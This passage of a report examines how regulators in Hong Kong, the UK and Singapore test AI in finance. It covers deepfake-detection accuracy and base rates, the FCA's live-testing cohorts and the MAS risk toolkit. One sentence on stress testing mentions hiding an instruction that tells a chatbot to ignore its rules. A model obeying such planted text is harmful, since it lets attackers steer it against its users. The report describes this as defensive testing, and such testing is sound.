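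Suppliers have since replaced the models tested in these studies. Newer models have broader knowledge, so they should catch more errors. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve, so a bank can't assume that the next version will solve the problem.

Some checks don't need a model. Ordinary software can compare every number in a reply with the numbers in the clause, and it will catch "90 days" in place of "60 days" every time. The bank can use the model for things ordinary software can't do, such as judging whether an explanation is clear. Staff should also read a random sample of the replies the model approves.

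The HKMA has not published how often the judges in the second cohort agreed with people, missed errors or rejected good replies.

### A translation that staff can't read

HSBC tested a system that turns text into sign language, so that deaf customers can get information and use banking services more easily. Written Chinese or English may be a second language for people who have signed since childhood, so a signed explanation of a loan could be much clearer to them than a leaflet.

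It is also unusually hard to check. Sign languages have their own grammar, and facial expressions can change the meaning of a sentence. Few bank employees could spot a mistake, so sending doubtful cases to staff would not help unless the reviewer signs fluently. Measures such as BLEU are no use for a video of a signing figure. The best test would be to show the videos to deaf customers and ask them what the penalty is and when it applies.

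HSBC calls the trial successful in 信報財經新聞's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*, but gives no results and does not say whether deaf people took part. Text-to-sign translation also works in only one direction, so a customer with a question still has to type it or find an interpreter.

### Detecting fake selfies

A criminal who opens an account remotely can use AI to put the face from a stolen identity card onto their own selfie, or to create a fictitious person.

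Ping An Digital Bank tested a system that checks selfies as customers take them and flags faces that look forged or altered. The bank's chief executive reported a detection accuracy of over 96% in a press release, republished by LiveNews.co.nz as *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA's Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). This is the only performance figure from the cohort that a bank has publicised widely. The release omits the number of images, the share that were fake, how the bank made the fakes and how often the system flagged a real face.

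The bank's partner, OneConnect, belongs to the same Ping An group. OneConnect's commercial platform has a detection rate above 99%, according to an article promoting the company. Both figures may be right, since they could come from different images or measure different things. But both come from companies with an interest in the product, and neither company has published an independent test.

HSBC tested a detector for deepfake photos and altered identity documents but published no figures. An HSBC executive said the sandbox let the bank test and improve its ideas before considering wider use, which suggests the detector was not yet in general use.

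### What 96% accuracy means

Even with 96% accuracy, the customers the system flags are usually genuine, because nearly all selfies are real.

Suppose 1 selfie in 1,000 is fake, and the detector is right 96% of the time on both real and fake images. Out of 100,000 selfies, 100 are fake and the detector catches 96 of them. It also wrongly flags 4% of the 99,900 real ones, or 3,996. Only 96 of the 4,092 flagged selfies, about 2.3%, are fake.

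The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real fakes = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of selfies that are fake, d is the detection rate (the share of fakes that the system catches) and f is the false alarm rate (the share of real selfies that it flags). When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f.

Fakes may be even rarer than 1 in 1,000. OneConnect reports more than 90 million uses of its technology in mainland China and more than 20,000 blocked attacks, or roughly one blocked attack per 4,500 uses. This rate is rough because it leaves out attacks the system missed, and one attack may involve several uses. At that rate, only about 0.5% of the alarms from a detector with 96% accuracy would be correct.

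Even these calculations assume that the detector does equally well on real and fake images, which Ping An Digital Bank has not claimed. If half of the test images were fake, each detector below would score 96%. The last three columns show how each would perform on 100,000 selfies, 100 of them fake.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes missed | Real customers flagged | Share of alarms that are real fakes |
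|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7% | 1 | 6,993 | 1.4% |
| 96% | 4% | 4 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| 92.1% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 48% |

The third detector misses the most fakes but is probably the most useful, because staff could realistically investigate its 192 alarms. With the first, they would have to check more than 7,000 to find 99 fakes, and might well start dismissing alarms without looking closely.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the bank does next. If it rejects the application automatically, thousands of honest people can't open an account and may never learn why, whereas a short video call would take them only a few minutes. A second check that is also right 96% of the time would raise the share of fakes among the remaining alarms from 2.3% to about 37%, and the two checks together would still catch 92 of the 100 fakes. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes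 from the first. A detector that flags a real selfie because the phone smooths the customer's skin will probably flag the next selfie from that phone too.

### The figures a bank would have to publish

To judge such a tool, readers need the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, with the number of images behind each. If a detector catches 48 of 50 fakes, its measured detection rate is 96%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

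They also need results on forgery methods missing from the detector's training data. A detector may learn the traces that one image generator leaves, such as odd textures around the hair, and fail when criminals switch to another. A fair test therefore leaves some generators out of the training data and uses them only for testing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. On its images, openly available detectors scored 45% lower than on older test sets, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

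Criminals can also try more than once. If each fake has a 4% chance of getting past the detector and the attempts are independent, a criminal who submits 20 different fakes has a 56% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting repeated attempts from the same phone may therefore protect a bank as much as a better detector.

Several banks in the cohort planned to attack their own systems with AI-made fakes, which is the right way to look for such gaps. The banks have good reason not to publish which fakes succeeded, because criminals would copy them. But the HKMA could publish combined success rates for familiar and unfamiliar methods without describing the methods.

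## The United Kingdom: testing with real customers

Most of Hong Kong's trials stopped before any customer could act on what the AI produced, but the FCA lets firms test on the public. Its AI Lab opened in October 2024 and runs two services. According to the FCA's announcement of the first live-testing cohort, the Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still exploring an idea, and AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use AI in live markets.

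### The Supercharged Sandbox

Participants get high-performance computing, enriched datasets and advanced AI tools, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia supplies computing power and software, and the technology firm NayaOne hosts the platform and its data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, joined the suppliers in July 2026.

Suppose a start-up wants to warn people who are heading for unmanageable debt. It needs months of spending records from thousands of people, and no bank will give them to a company with an untested idea. With synthetic records and borrowed computers, the start-up can find out in a few weeks whether its model detects the warning signs at all. If it doesn't, the start-up has lost little and no customer has received a false alarm.

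A good result on synthetic data means less, because software that generates synthetic records reproduces common patterns well and rare ones badly, and people in financial trouble often have unusual accounts. Their income may be irregular, or a partner may control their spending. Synthetic customers also can't react. The start-up can use them to test whether its model spots a person in difficulty, but it needs a trial with real people to learn whether that person would read the warning, ignore it, or panic and take out an expensive loan.

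### From application to monitoring

The law firm Linklaters traces live testing to the AI Sprint, which the FCA held in early 2025. That April, the FCA set out its plan in *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), and 67 organisations responded. Many firms described AI trials that showed technical merit but went no further because of uncertainty about the rules or a shortage of skilled staff. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) calls this "POC paralysis", where POC stands for "proof of concept", an early trial.

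The FCA wants the programme to help more firms launch AI products as well as to protect customers. For customers, a test that leads a firm to abandon a harmful product is at least as valuable as one that ends in a launch, though it would be easy to count only launches as successes.

To apply for the FCA's AI live testing service, a firm needs a mature proof of concept that it intends to release soon, such as a lender's chatbot for customers who have fallen behind on their repayments. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) notes that participation is voluntary and open to firms active in UK financial markets, but that they have to compete for places. The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each, and said it might take more depending on the range of uses and how well they represented the sector.

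Once the FCA admits the lender, the FCA's regulatory team and a technical partner, Advai, help it with what the FCA lists as governance, risk management and monitoring. The lender must then decide what counts as a good result. Counting the customers who are still keeping up with an affordable repayment plan six months later would be a better measure than counting polite replies or accepted plans. *FS25/5* (2025), the FCA's web page for its consultation, says the programme will explore "output-driven validation", which broadly means judging a system by what it produces instead of how it works internally.

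Some respondents went further, suggesting that reliably good outcomes might be enough assurance even if nobody could explain each step of the model's reasoning. This argument is fair for a tool that sorts incoming letters but weaker for the lender's chatbot, because a customer who is refused a payment break needs a reason they can challenge, even if the chatbot has a high average success rate.

The lender then releases the chatbot in what the FCA calls a controlled market environment. It might begin with a few hundred customers, keep staff on hand to take over, and decide in advance how many serious errors would stop the trial. Respondents stressed that firms also need a plan for when the software crashes. A chatbot that stops responding can harm a customer about to miss a payment deadline as much as one that gives a wrong answer.

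During the trial, the lender monitors how the chatbot performs. Respondents were worried about data drift, which happens when the data a model receives in use becomes different from the data it was trained on. If mortgage rates jump, for instance, homeowners with good salaries may start using the chatbot, and their problems differ from those of earlier customers. Some respondents also wanted firms to track "outcome drift", meaning changes in who gets accepted, denied or flagged, and why. Outcome drift can happen without data drift. If the lender changed its own policy, for example, it could offer fewer people a payment break even though the chatbot classified customers as accurately as before.

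Under the programme's terms of reference, the FCA and the firm assess the findings together. The FCA authorises firms rather than individual AI systems, so it does not certify the chatbot at the end, and the lender remains responsible for deciding whether to launch it.

### How much a live test can show

Testing with real customers is more realistic, but a small live test can still miss serious harm. If p is the true share of customers whom a system harms, the chance of seeing no harm among n independent customers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A lender that tests its chatbot on 3,000 customers and finds no serious harm can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it then offers the chatbot to 500,000 people, the chatbot could still seriously harm almost 500 of them.

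The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If 150 of the 3,000 customers have a serious mental health problem, finding no harm among them only shows that the rate of harm for such customers is probably below 2%. The lender could get a better estimate by including more of them in the trial, but that would put at risk the people it most needs to protect. It makes more sense to try the chatbot first on simulated conversations, written with debt advisers, and then to admit vulnerable customers while a member of staff follows each exchange.

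The lender also needs a fair comparison. Customers who choose a chatbot are probably younger and more at ease with technology than those who phone, so they might do better whichever service they used. The lender could solve this by assigning customers at random to the chatbot or to staff, as long as anyone could switch to a person on request. If staff handle 90% of cases correctly and the chatbot 95%, the lender would need to review about 430 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many firms have never measured how often their staff get such cases right, so they would have to do that first.

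Some harm takes longer to appear than a trial lasts. The second cohort has at most nine months, which is enough to see whether a repayment plan fails early, but an unsuitable investment can look fine for years. For investments, a firm has to rely on signs it can observe sooner, such as whether customers can say in their own words what they might lose.

### The technical partner

Advai is a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI systems. According to the FCA, Advai provides independent technical evidence and helps participants with questions about risk management and live monitoring.

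In automated testing of a chatbot, software usually generates thousands of variations on a customer's message and records which ones cause a failure. It might misspell words, mix two languages, or hide an instruction telling the chatbot to ignore its rules. A significant number of respondents to the consultation wanted the programme to emphasise this kind of stress test. Many pointed out that all AI models have weaknesses that only show up in use. That is a good argument for live testing and a reason to keep monitoring after it ends.

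Advai's role gives the UK scheme an advantage over the Hong Kong sandbox, where banks scored their own trials. An outside specialist can ask several firms the same questions and has less reason to want a particular product to pass. But Advai is not fully independent, because it sells testing to the industry and gains if firms conclude that they need more of it. It also responded to the consultation. The best safeguard would be to publish Advai's methods and results, which the FCA could do in its evaluation report.

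### Which rules apply, and what customers can do if something goes wrong

Firms in live testing get no general exemption from the rules. The terms of reference allow for waivers, but UK law lets the FCA waive a rule only if complying with it would be unduly burdensome for the firm or would not achieve the rule's purpose. The waiver must also not harm the FCA's objectives, which include consumer protection. The announcement of the second cohort mentions no waivers. Respondents mostly hoped for "regulatory comfort", for example individual guidance on what a rule requires in their case.

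The main rule for these tests is the Consumer Duty. It came into force on 31 July 2023, and a year later for products no longer on sale, according to the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024). Firms have a general obligation to act to deliver good outcomes. They must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial goals. The Duty covers four areas: the design of products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support.

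The lender's chatbot could fail in any of these areas. It might suit people with a regular salary but not the self-employed, or steer customers towards a plan with high charges. It might explain the plan in terms customers can't follow, or make it hard to reach a person. A waiver would be of little use, because a firm that needs to be excused from delivering good outcomes isn't ready to test on real customers.

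Testing has legal consequences because firms are banned from causing foreseeable harm. If the lender's trial shows that the chatbot overlooks customers who mention suicide, the lender can no longer argue that it could not have foreseen this. That ought to make firms fix the faults they find, but it could also tempt them to test less thoroughly. A few firms asked the FCA for a "safe harbour", under which participants that shared their findings, including failures, would receive proportionate regulatory comfort. This would encourage honesty, provided it covered only the disclosure and did not excuse firms that failed to fix the fault.

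Customers keep their usual routes to redress. Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms*, a summary of the regulator's 2024 position on AI, explains that firms remain responsible when their use of AI breaks the rules and must deal with complaints fairly and promptly. A firm usually has eight weeks to give its final answer. A customer who is still unhappy can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order compensation. Mondaq lists it among the remedies for harm caused by AI. This route matters more because individuals can't sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty alone.

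Customers complain only about harm they notice. A customer who receives an abusive reply will probably complain, but one who never hears about a cheaper repayment plan doesn't know that anything went wrong. The firm has to look for such cases itself, and the Duty already requires it to monitor whether customers get good outcomes. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms do this. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), smaller firms may use a limited set of indicators if they can show how they identify and deal with harm. In a live test, the lender could go further and contact everyone who received a faulty answer, because it has a record of every conversation.

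The announcement of the second cohort does not give the number of customers or mention what firms have told them about the tests. In 2015 the FCA left open the possibility of testing on customers without their knowledge. Customers using a debt chatbot have a strong interest in knowing about a test, because they might word a sensitive message differently or ask to speak to a person.

### What the 67 responses said

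The FCA published its summary of the responses in September 2025 as Feedback Statement FS25/5. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. The rest came from organisations such as consultancies, technology companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups. Of the 34 respondents that agreed to be named, many sell AI tools or compliance services, and none is an established consumer group such as Which? or Citizens Advice. The responses are good evidence of what worries the industry, but they contain opinions and experience, not measurements. The FCA stated that the summary did not set out its own views.

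Accountability was one of the main concerns. Some respondents said it was often unclear who should look after a model once it was in use. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a business. If a firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can act against that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A few respondents argued that nobody knows what "reasonable steps" means for AI, so executives who fear for their careers hold back. One firm said that, anecdotally, people expect an AI system to be near perfect even when it already does better than a human could.

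The regime is meant to make executives a little afraid, since an executive with nothing at stake might approve anything. But if the standard is unclear, cautious executives reject good projects as well as bad ones. An executive deciding on the debt chatbot would benefit from a concrete list: results for vulnerable customers, staff error rates for comparison, a limit at which the trial stops, and a named person with the authority to stop it. Live testing could produce such lists for a range of uses.

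Respondents also worried about models rented from suppliers. A firm may be unable to get details of a model's algorithms, known biases or margins of error because the supplier can't or won't provide them, so some firms rely on models they build themselves. Respondents feared that the FCA might later decide they had tested a supplier's model too little. A few asked the regulator to use live testing to work out what a firm's responsibilities are when a supplier refuses to provide these details.

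A lender can't inspect how a rented model was trained, but it can still test the model extensively without the supplier's help. It can ask the model thousands of its customers' typical questions, check the answers, and repeat the test whenever the supplier announces a new version. To catch unannounced changes, it can run a short set of test questions every day and look for sudden differences in the answers. These tests show whether a mistake would harm the lender's customers, though not why the model makes it.

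Many respondents wanted the programme to prioritise systems that deal directly with consumers or make important decisions about them. They also called for tests of tools that identify and support vulnerable people. Some suggested involving consumers in the testing, and others proposed simulating a crisis in which markets fall sharply or customers' circumstances change all at once. A live trial in a calm year can't show how the debt chatbot would perform if a recession tripled the number of people asking for help.

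Respondents disagreed about whether firms can adequately evaluate the most capable models. A few saw a conflict between wanting more powerful models and being able to validate them. Many also proposed that scrutiny should depend on how critical a decision is and how autonomous the system is, rather than on a statistical risk score. This is sensible because a model with a 1% error rate does far more damage when it freezes accounts than when it suggests headings for a memo.

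Most respondents wanted the FCA to promote shared learning, with repeated calls for anonymised case studies and success stories. Respondents also wanted their dealings with the live-testing team kept separate from ordinary supervision. These requests are in tension because case studies are more useful when firms report their mistakes openly, but firms that do so have more to fear if their supervisors read them. Some respondents suggested a repository of anonymised performance data and AI incident reports that firms would submit to the FCA. It would be most valuable if it included failures as well as successes.

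### The two cohorts

The first cohort began work with the FCA in October 2025, and the second in April 2026. The FCA has named the participants and described their uses of AI in general terms.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Firms named | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
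| Uses described | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement, complaints, spending decisions | Targeted support for investments, credit score insights, agentic payments, money laundering detection, customer identity checks |

MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports the uses being tested in the first cohort. Many are for retail customers, so the cohort is much closer to what respondents had asked for than Hong Kong's first group of trials, which mainly produced tools for staff. The FCA's descriptions don't match each use to a firm. An outsider can guess that Experian, a credit reference agency, is testing the credit score insights, but can't tell which firm is testing debt support.

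Complaints handling deserves particular attention because customers depend on it when another AI system has failed. Suppose a customer writes that the debt chatbot "told me I could skip May, and now there's a charge". If a model classifies this as a question about charges, the customer gets an explanation of the charges and may never receive the formal reply that would tell them about the ombudsman. The number of recorded complaints would fall, and the firm might take that as evidence that the chatbot works. To check for this, the firm could have staff read a random sample of messages the model did not classify as complaints.

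One of the uses in the second cohort is targeted support, which UK firms have been able to offer since April 2026. A firm suggests a product or action to a group of customers in similar circumstances, without giving each of them full personal advice. AI could help a firm decide who belongs in which group. Two 60-year-olds with the same large savings look alike in most records even if one is terminally ill, but the same suggestion could be good for one and bad for the other. A trial would need to measure how often the system puts customers in the wrong group and how often those customers notice.

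Even credit score insights, which only give customers information, can lead to harm because people act on them. A tool might correctly tell a customer that using a credit card regularly could raise their score, and the customer might then run up a debt. A firm that measured only the explanation's accuracy would miss this. It would have to follow what customers did next, which live testing allows.

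The second cohort also varies in its technology, which includes small language models and neurosymbolic AI, a combination of a neural network and explicit rules. In the debt example, the network could interpret the customer's message while a fixed rule blocked any repayment plan that cost more than the customer had left each month. The lender can test such a rule completely because it always gives the same result for the same figures. The network can still extract the wrong income from the message, so the lender has to test it separately.

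Testing of the second cohort runs until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Neither cohort has full results yet. The first cohort started more than a year before the evaluation is due, so some of its products may reach the wider public before anyone outside the programme can read the results. The evaluation will be most useful if it gives the number of customers in each trial, the error rates for the AI and for staff, the complaints, and any uses that firms changed or dropped.

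### The dispute over existing rules

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for the regulators to run stress tests based on AI-related shocks, among other measures. It also recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

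The FCA still holds that existing rules are enough. It told the committee that its approach was technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, and that it relied on the Consumer Duty, the senior managers' regime and the rules on operational resilience, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which leaves the Duty and the senior managers' regime unchanged, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains. In October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

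There is a good case for this position. A rule written in 2023 for chatbots that only answered questions would already be out of date, whereas a duty to avoid foreseeable harm applies to any technology. Detailed rules can also encourage firms to treat compliance as a checklist. For example, a lender could label its chatbot as AI, as required, and still give bad advice.

Respondents to the FCA's consultation said it was unclear how financial rules apply to the design, validation and monitoring of AI models, especially in credit, advice and fraud detection. Without clear direction, they said, firms act cautiously or leave the decision to internal committees that focus on the worst case. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that have produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal powers. Start-ups, unlike large banks, often can't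 afford lawyers to reconcile these documents.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the committee asked for guidance on how existing rules apply. Someone who thinks the Consumer Duty is the right rule may still want to know how many vulnerable customers a lender must include in a test before it launches a debt chatbot. Live testing is one way to answer such questions, but it is slow, and only about 15 firms have taken part.

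### The paper of October 2026

The FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October 2026, before the committee's deadline. Latham & Watkins, in the analysis that LawFuel reprinted, identifies three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham expects closer supervision of AI and advises companies to compare each of their AI uses with the paper's examples. The paper creates no new rules, but a company that ignores a published example of poor practice will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable steps.

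The FCA combined lessons from the sandbox with lessons from ordinary supervision in the paper, so its examples are weak evidence of what a trial can catch. Several of the FCA's other findings on the same three subjects have a clearer origin.

| Finding | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Risk of overreliance on AI providers | The October paper, which combines sandbox work, supervision and industry engagement |
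| Firms struggle to check whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own risk framework | Engagement with about 140 firms in 2025 |
| Senior leaders may need a clearer view of how advanced AI affects cyber risk and dependence on suppliers | Engagement with firms on cyber resilience, 2026 |
| Good practice: an AI tool that checks call recordings for signs of vulnerability | Feedback on firms' treatment of vulnerable customers |
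| Unclear responsibility for a model after launch | Consultation on live testing, 2025 |

Most of these findings come from what firms told the regulator or what it saw in ordinary supervision, and none was measured in a live test.

Linklaters reports that the FCA praised a firm for using AI to search call recordings for signs that customers were vulnerable, such as mentions of an illness or a bereavement. The tool looks for the kind of detail that Hong Kong's "elderly retiree" filter would delete. Linklaters also warns that AI may build in assumptions that harm some of a firm's customers. A tool trained mostly on people who say "I'm depressed" may miss someone who says "I've not been myself since March". Staff who rely on the tool may also listen less carefully, so a customer it misses could be worse off than without it. The firm would need to check separately how well the tool works for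 customers with strong accents or limited English.

*AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), published by the law firm WilmerHale six months before the paper, set out the FCA's likely concerns about governance. WilmerHale says firms risk enforcement if they fail to treat AI decisions as governed business decisions, or if they use data that is outdated, unrepresentative or unsuitable for the purpose, or whose limits the decision-makers don't understand. Senior managers stay accountable even when a supplier runs the system. This is a law firm's reading of the regulator's view and contains no trial results. On that reading, if the lender's chatbot quotes last year's policy on payment breaks because nobody had the job of replacing the old document, the mistake is also a governance failure.

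The trade magazine Insurance Post led its story on the FCA's guidance with the danger of depending on a few suppliers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The FCA had already found in its 2025 discussions with firms that assessing suppliers' AI was a "challenge" (MLex, 2026, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*). UK operational resilience rules require banks, insurers and other large firms to identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each is tolerable. Respondents to the live-testing consultation wanted firms to include AI in this planning and to test what happens when a model fails or gets worse.

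A firm can depend on a supplier in ways less obvious than a contract. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 80% of customer enquiries, and the bank has cut its support team to match. If the model goes down for two days, the remaining staff face five times their normal number of enquiries. Customers can still ask to speak to a person, but the queue makes that option almost useless. If several banks rent the same model, they all have this problem at once and can't borrow staff from each other. The Supercharged Sandbox may add slightly to such dependence, because a start-up that builds its first product with one supplier's tools has a reason to stay with that supplier. The FCA could reduce this risk by asking participants to repeat their main tests on a second model.

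A live test could measure this kind of dependence directly. The firm would switch off the AI for an hour at a busy time, with extra staff in reserve, and record how long customers waited and how many gave up. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's work on cyber resilience describes other controls, including limits on what a model may do and human approval for higher-risk actions. These controls matter more when a system can act on a customer's account. The FCA addressed such systems in separate guidance in November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

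## Singapore: shared risk handbooks and independent testers

Singapore's main programme for AI in finance, Project MindForge, is an industry consortium led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Its members pool what they know about the risks of AI, and have produced prototypes, handbooks and case studies of their own practice. MindForge is not strictly a sandbox like those in Hong Kong and the UK, where banks apply to test a particular product under their regulator's guidance.

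A supervised trial can produce evidence about one system, such as how often a chatbot quotes the wrong penalty, while a MindForge case study describes how a bank organises its checks. Other firms can copy those checks, but outsiders must rely on the bank's claim that they work. Singapore's technology regulator runs a separate programme, open to all industries, in which outside specialists test particular products.

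### From 40 risks to a toolkit

MAS had worked this way before. It issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, and a consortium developed methods for applying them from 2020 to 2023, according to Linklaters. MindForge followed in mid-2023.

The first phase covered only banks and ended in May 2024 with a white paper. The consortium sorted 40 risks of generative AI into seven dimensions, including fairness and bias, and built prototypes. A prototype can show that an idea is feasible, but it is weak evidence that a finished product would be safe to use with customers.

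The list of risks is useful because banks tend to test for the errors they already expect. One less obvious risk is overconfidence, where a model presents uncertain information as certain. Suppose a bank's economists write that interest rates "may fall if inflation slows", and a summary for customers says that rates will fall as inflation slows. The summary would pass a test for invented topics or figures. A tester using the list would also check whether the summary kept the economists' uncertainty. The list doesn't show how common each risk is, though, and few banks have the resources to test thoroughly for all 40.

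The second phase added insurers and asset managers, and also covered conventional AI and AI agents. It ended on 20 March 2026, when MAS released the AI Risk Management Toolkit, the work of 24 firms including DBS, OCBC, Prudential and BlackRock. The toolkit consists of a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook on putting the advice into practice, and 23 pages of case studies (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*).

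Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the technology partners, as the law firm Rajah & Tann notes. These companies understand the technology better than most banks do, but they also sell it, so they have an interest in how much evidence banks should demand from suppliers under the guidance.

Linklaters lists 17 "considerations" from the executives' handbook, several of which concern testing. Firms should choose relevant performance measures and, before deployment, test and review the system thoroughly and prepare monitoring and contingency plans. For the chatbot that answers savers' questions about fixed deposits, a bank might measure the share of penalties it quotes correctly and decide in advance how far that share could fall before staff took over. The bank might also release the chatbot to its own employees first. The consortium sensibly wants such precautions to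 increase with the risk, but two banks could do very different amounts of testing and both claim to follow this advice.

### DBS's coding assistant

The toolkit's case studies come from DBS, the private bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. They mainly describe how firms manage risk, using particular systems as examples.

DBS assesses each proposed use of AI against legal, security and ethical requirements, and examines the controls on its deployment. More important uses get more oversight, and accountability extends to senior management and the board. The bank also tracks all its AI models in a central repository. Without such a list, a bank may not know which of its products use a model when the supplier announces a fault in it.

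One of DBS's examples is CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant the bank built for its programmers. Its safeguards are human oversight, strict data controls and phased deployment.

Code is easier to test than most AI output because a programmer can run it. Suppose the assistant writes a function that charges a saver 60 days of interest for closing a deposit early. On S$10,000 at 3% a year, the penalty should be S$49.32 (10,000 × 0.03 × 60/365), and a test can check this automatically. Errors are harder to catch in cases nobody thought to test, such as a saver who closes the deposit after ten days and has earned less interest than the penalty. A reviewer may catch the omission, but probably reads less carefully as the assistant produces more code. Releasing the tool to a small group first limits how much faulty code reaches the bank's systems before anyone notices.

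DBS is describing its own controls, and Yeo reports no figures on CodeBuddy's errors or on how often programmers rejected its suggestions. Two other MindForge members, Standard Chartered and UOB, let outsiders test their systems in the technology regulator's programme, and the resulting case studies describe the tests much more clearly.

### The banks' guardrails

Four days after MAS released the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), according to Rajah & Tann. The cover is dated May 2025, so the advice may be almost a year older than its publication. Ten banks and the consultancy Accenture contributed. They drew on more than 30 uses of generative AI, which they grouped into seven categories: coding, transcription, translation, document summaries, content creation, knowledge search and process improvement.

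The banks chose ten common risks from MindForge's taxonomy and matched them with nine guardrails, meaning guidelines and processes that prevent or reduce harm. One guardrail, governance and training, applies to the whole bank, and the other eight apply to individual systems.

| Technical guardrails | Process guardrails |
|---|---|
| Filtering and control of inputs and outputs | Human in the loop |
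| Customised model design, such as fine-tuning | Monitoring and validation |
| Red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) | User feedback and improvement |
| Prompt design | Transparency and consent |

The advice on filters is detailed enough to use. A bank can search for fixed phrases, use a model to score text for unwanted content, or have a second language model check a draft and act on what it finds, for example by triggering a new draft. A rule against "guaranteed returns" is cheap to run and predictable, but it would miss "you can't lose". A model might catch both phrases, but with some unpredictable errors.

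Two of the suggestions need care. The association allows a bank to have the main model check its own output, depending on cost and performance, but the model may repeat its original mistake. It also suggests tools that replace undesirable words in a user's question or rephrase it, as Hong Kong's "elderly retiree" filter does. A bank would have to make sure that such a tool did not remove signs that the user is vulnerable.

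The association recommends few guardrails for simple internal tools and possibly the full range for complex or customer-facing ones. It advises most firmly that a bank should not use generative AI for a task if it can't afford to do so responsibly. The business case must therefore include the cost of safety checks. If a chatbot saves S$500,000 a year but needs S$600,000 worth of checks, the bank should drop it and keep its existing service.

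The handbook leaves out data leaks and weak control over suppliers because the committee that wrote it specialises in data management and wanted other committees to handle those risks. It also treats models' training data, and whether anyone can explain their outputs, as beyond a bank's current control. A bank that relied on this handbook alone would miss some of the main problems with rented models.

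### What MAS will expect

MAS consulted on a draft of its own AI risk management guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, but the guidelines are not yet in effect. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They describe what supervisors expect and let firms decide how to meet those expectations in proportion to their use of AI.

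Firms should have the expected oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027. They have another year to put in place controls over the life cycle of an AI system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft guidelines included testing among these controls. So a bank that launches a chatbot now has almost two years before the new testing expectations apply, although MAS can already supervise it under existing rules. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance on AI agents.

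According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the draft would require firms to test in proportion to the risk, add guardrails for weaknesses found during development, and have an independent review before deployment. Firms would also have to document their work well enough for a reviewer to understand it and potentially reproduce the results. Results are harder to reproduce when a language model's answers vary, so a useful record would include the model's version, its settings and the exact questions.

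For models from suppliers, the draft went further than the UK's rules do. Firms would have to test a supplier's product in their own use case and with their own data, and carry out "compensatory testing" if the supplier disclosed too little, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. For instance, if a supplier won't reveal how well its model understands Malay, the bank could write several hundred Malay questions to test it. Compensatory testing answers a question firms put to the FCA about what to do when a supplier refuses to provide details. Under the final guidelines, firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

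MAS also learned about testing from ordinary supervision. In December 2024 it published its observations on how financial institutions manage the risks of AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* summarises the tests, which include changing inputs slightly to see how much the output changes, checking results for particular groups of customers, and simulating attacks. A supervisor can ask any bank for such information, including banks that would never volunteer for a sandbox, but it mostly sees tests the banks had already decided to run.

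### Bringing in outside testers

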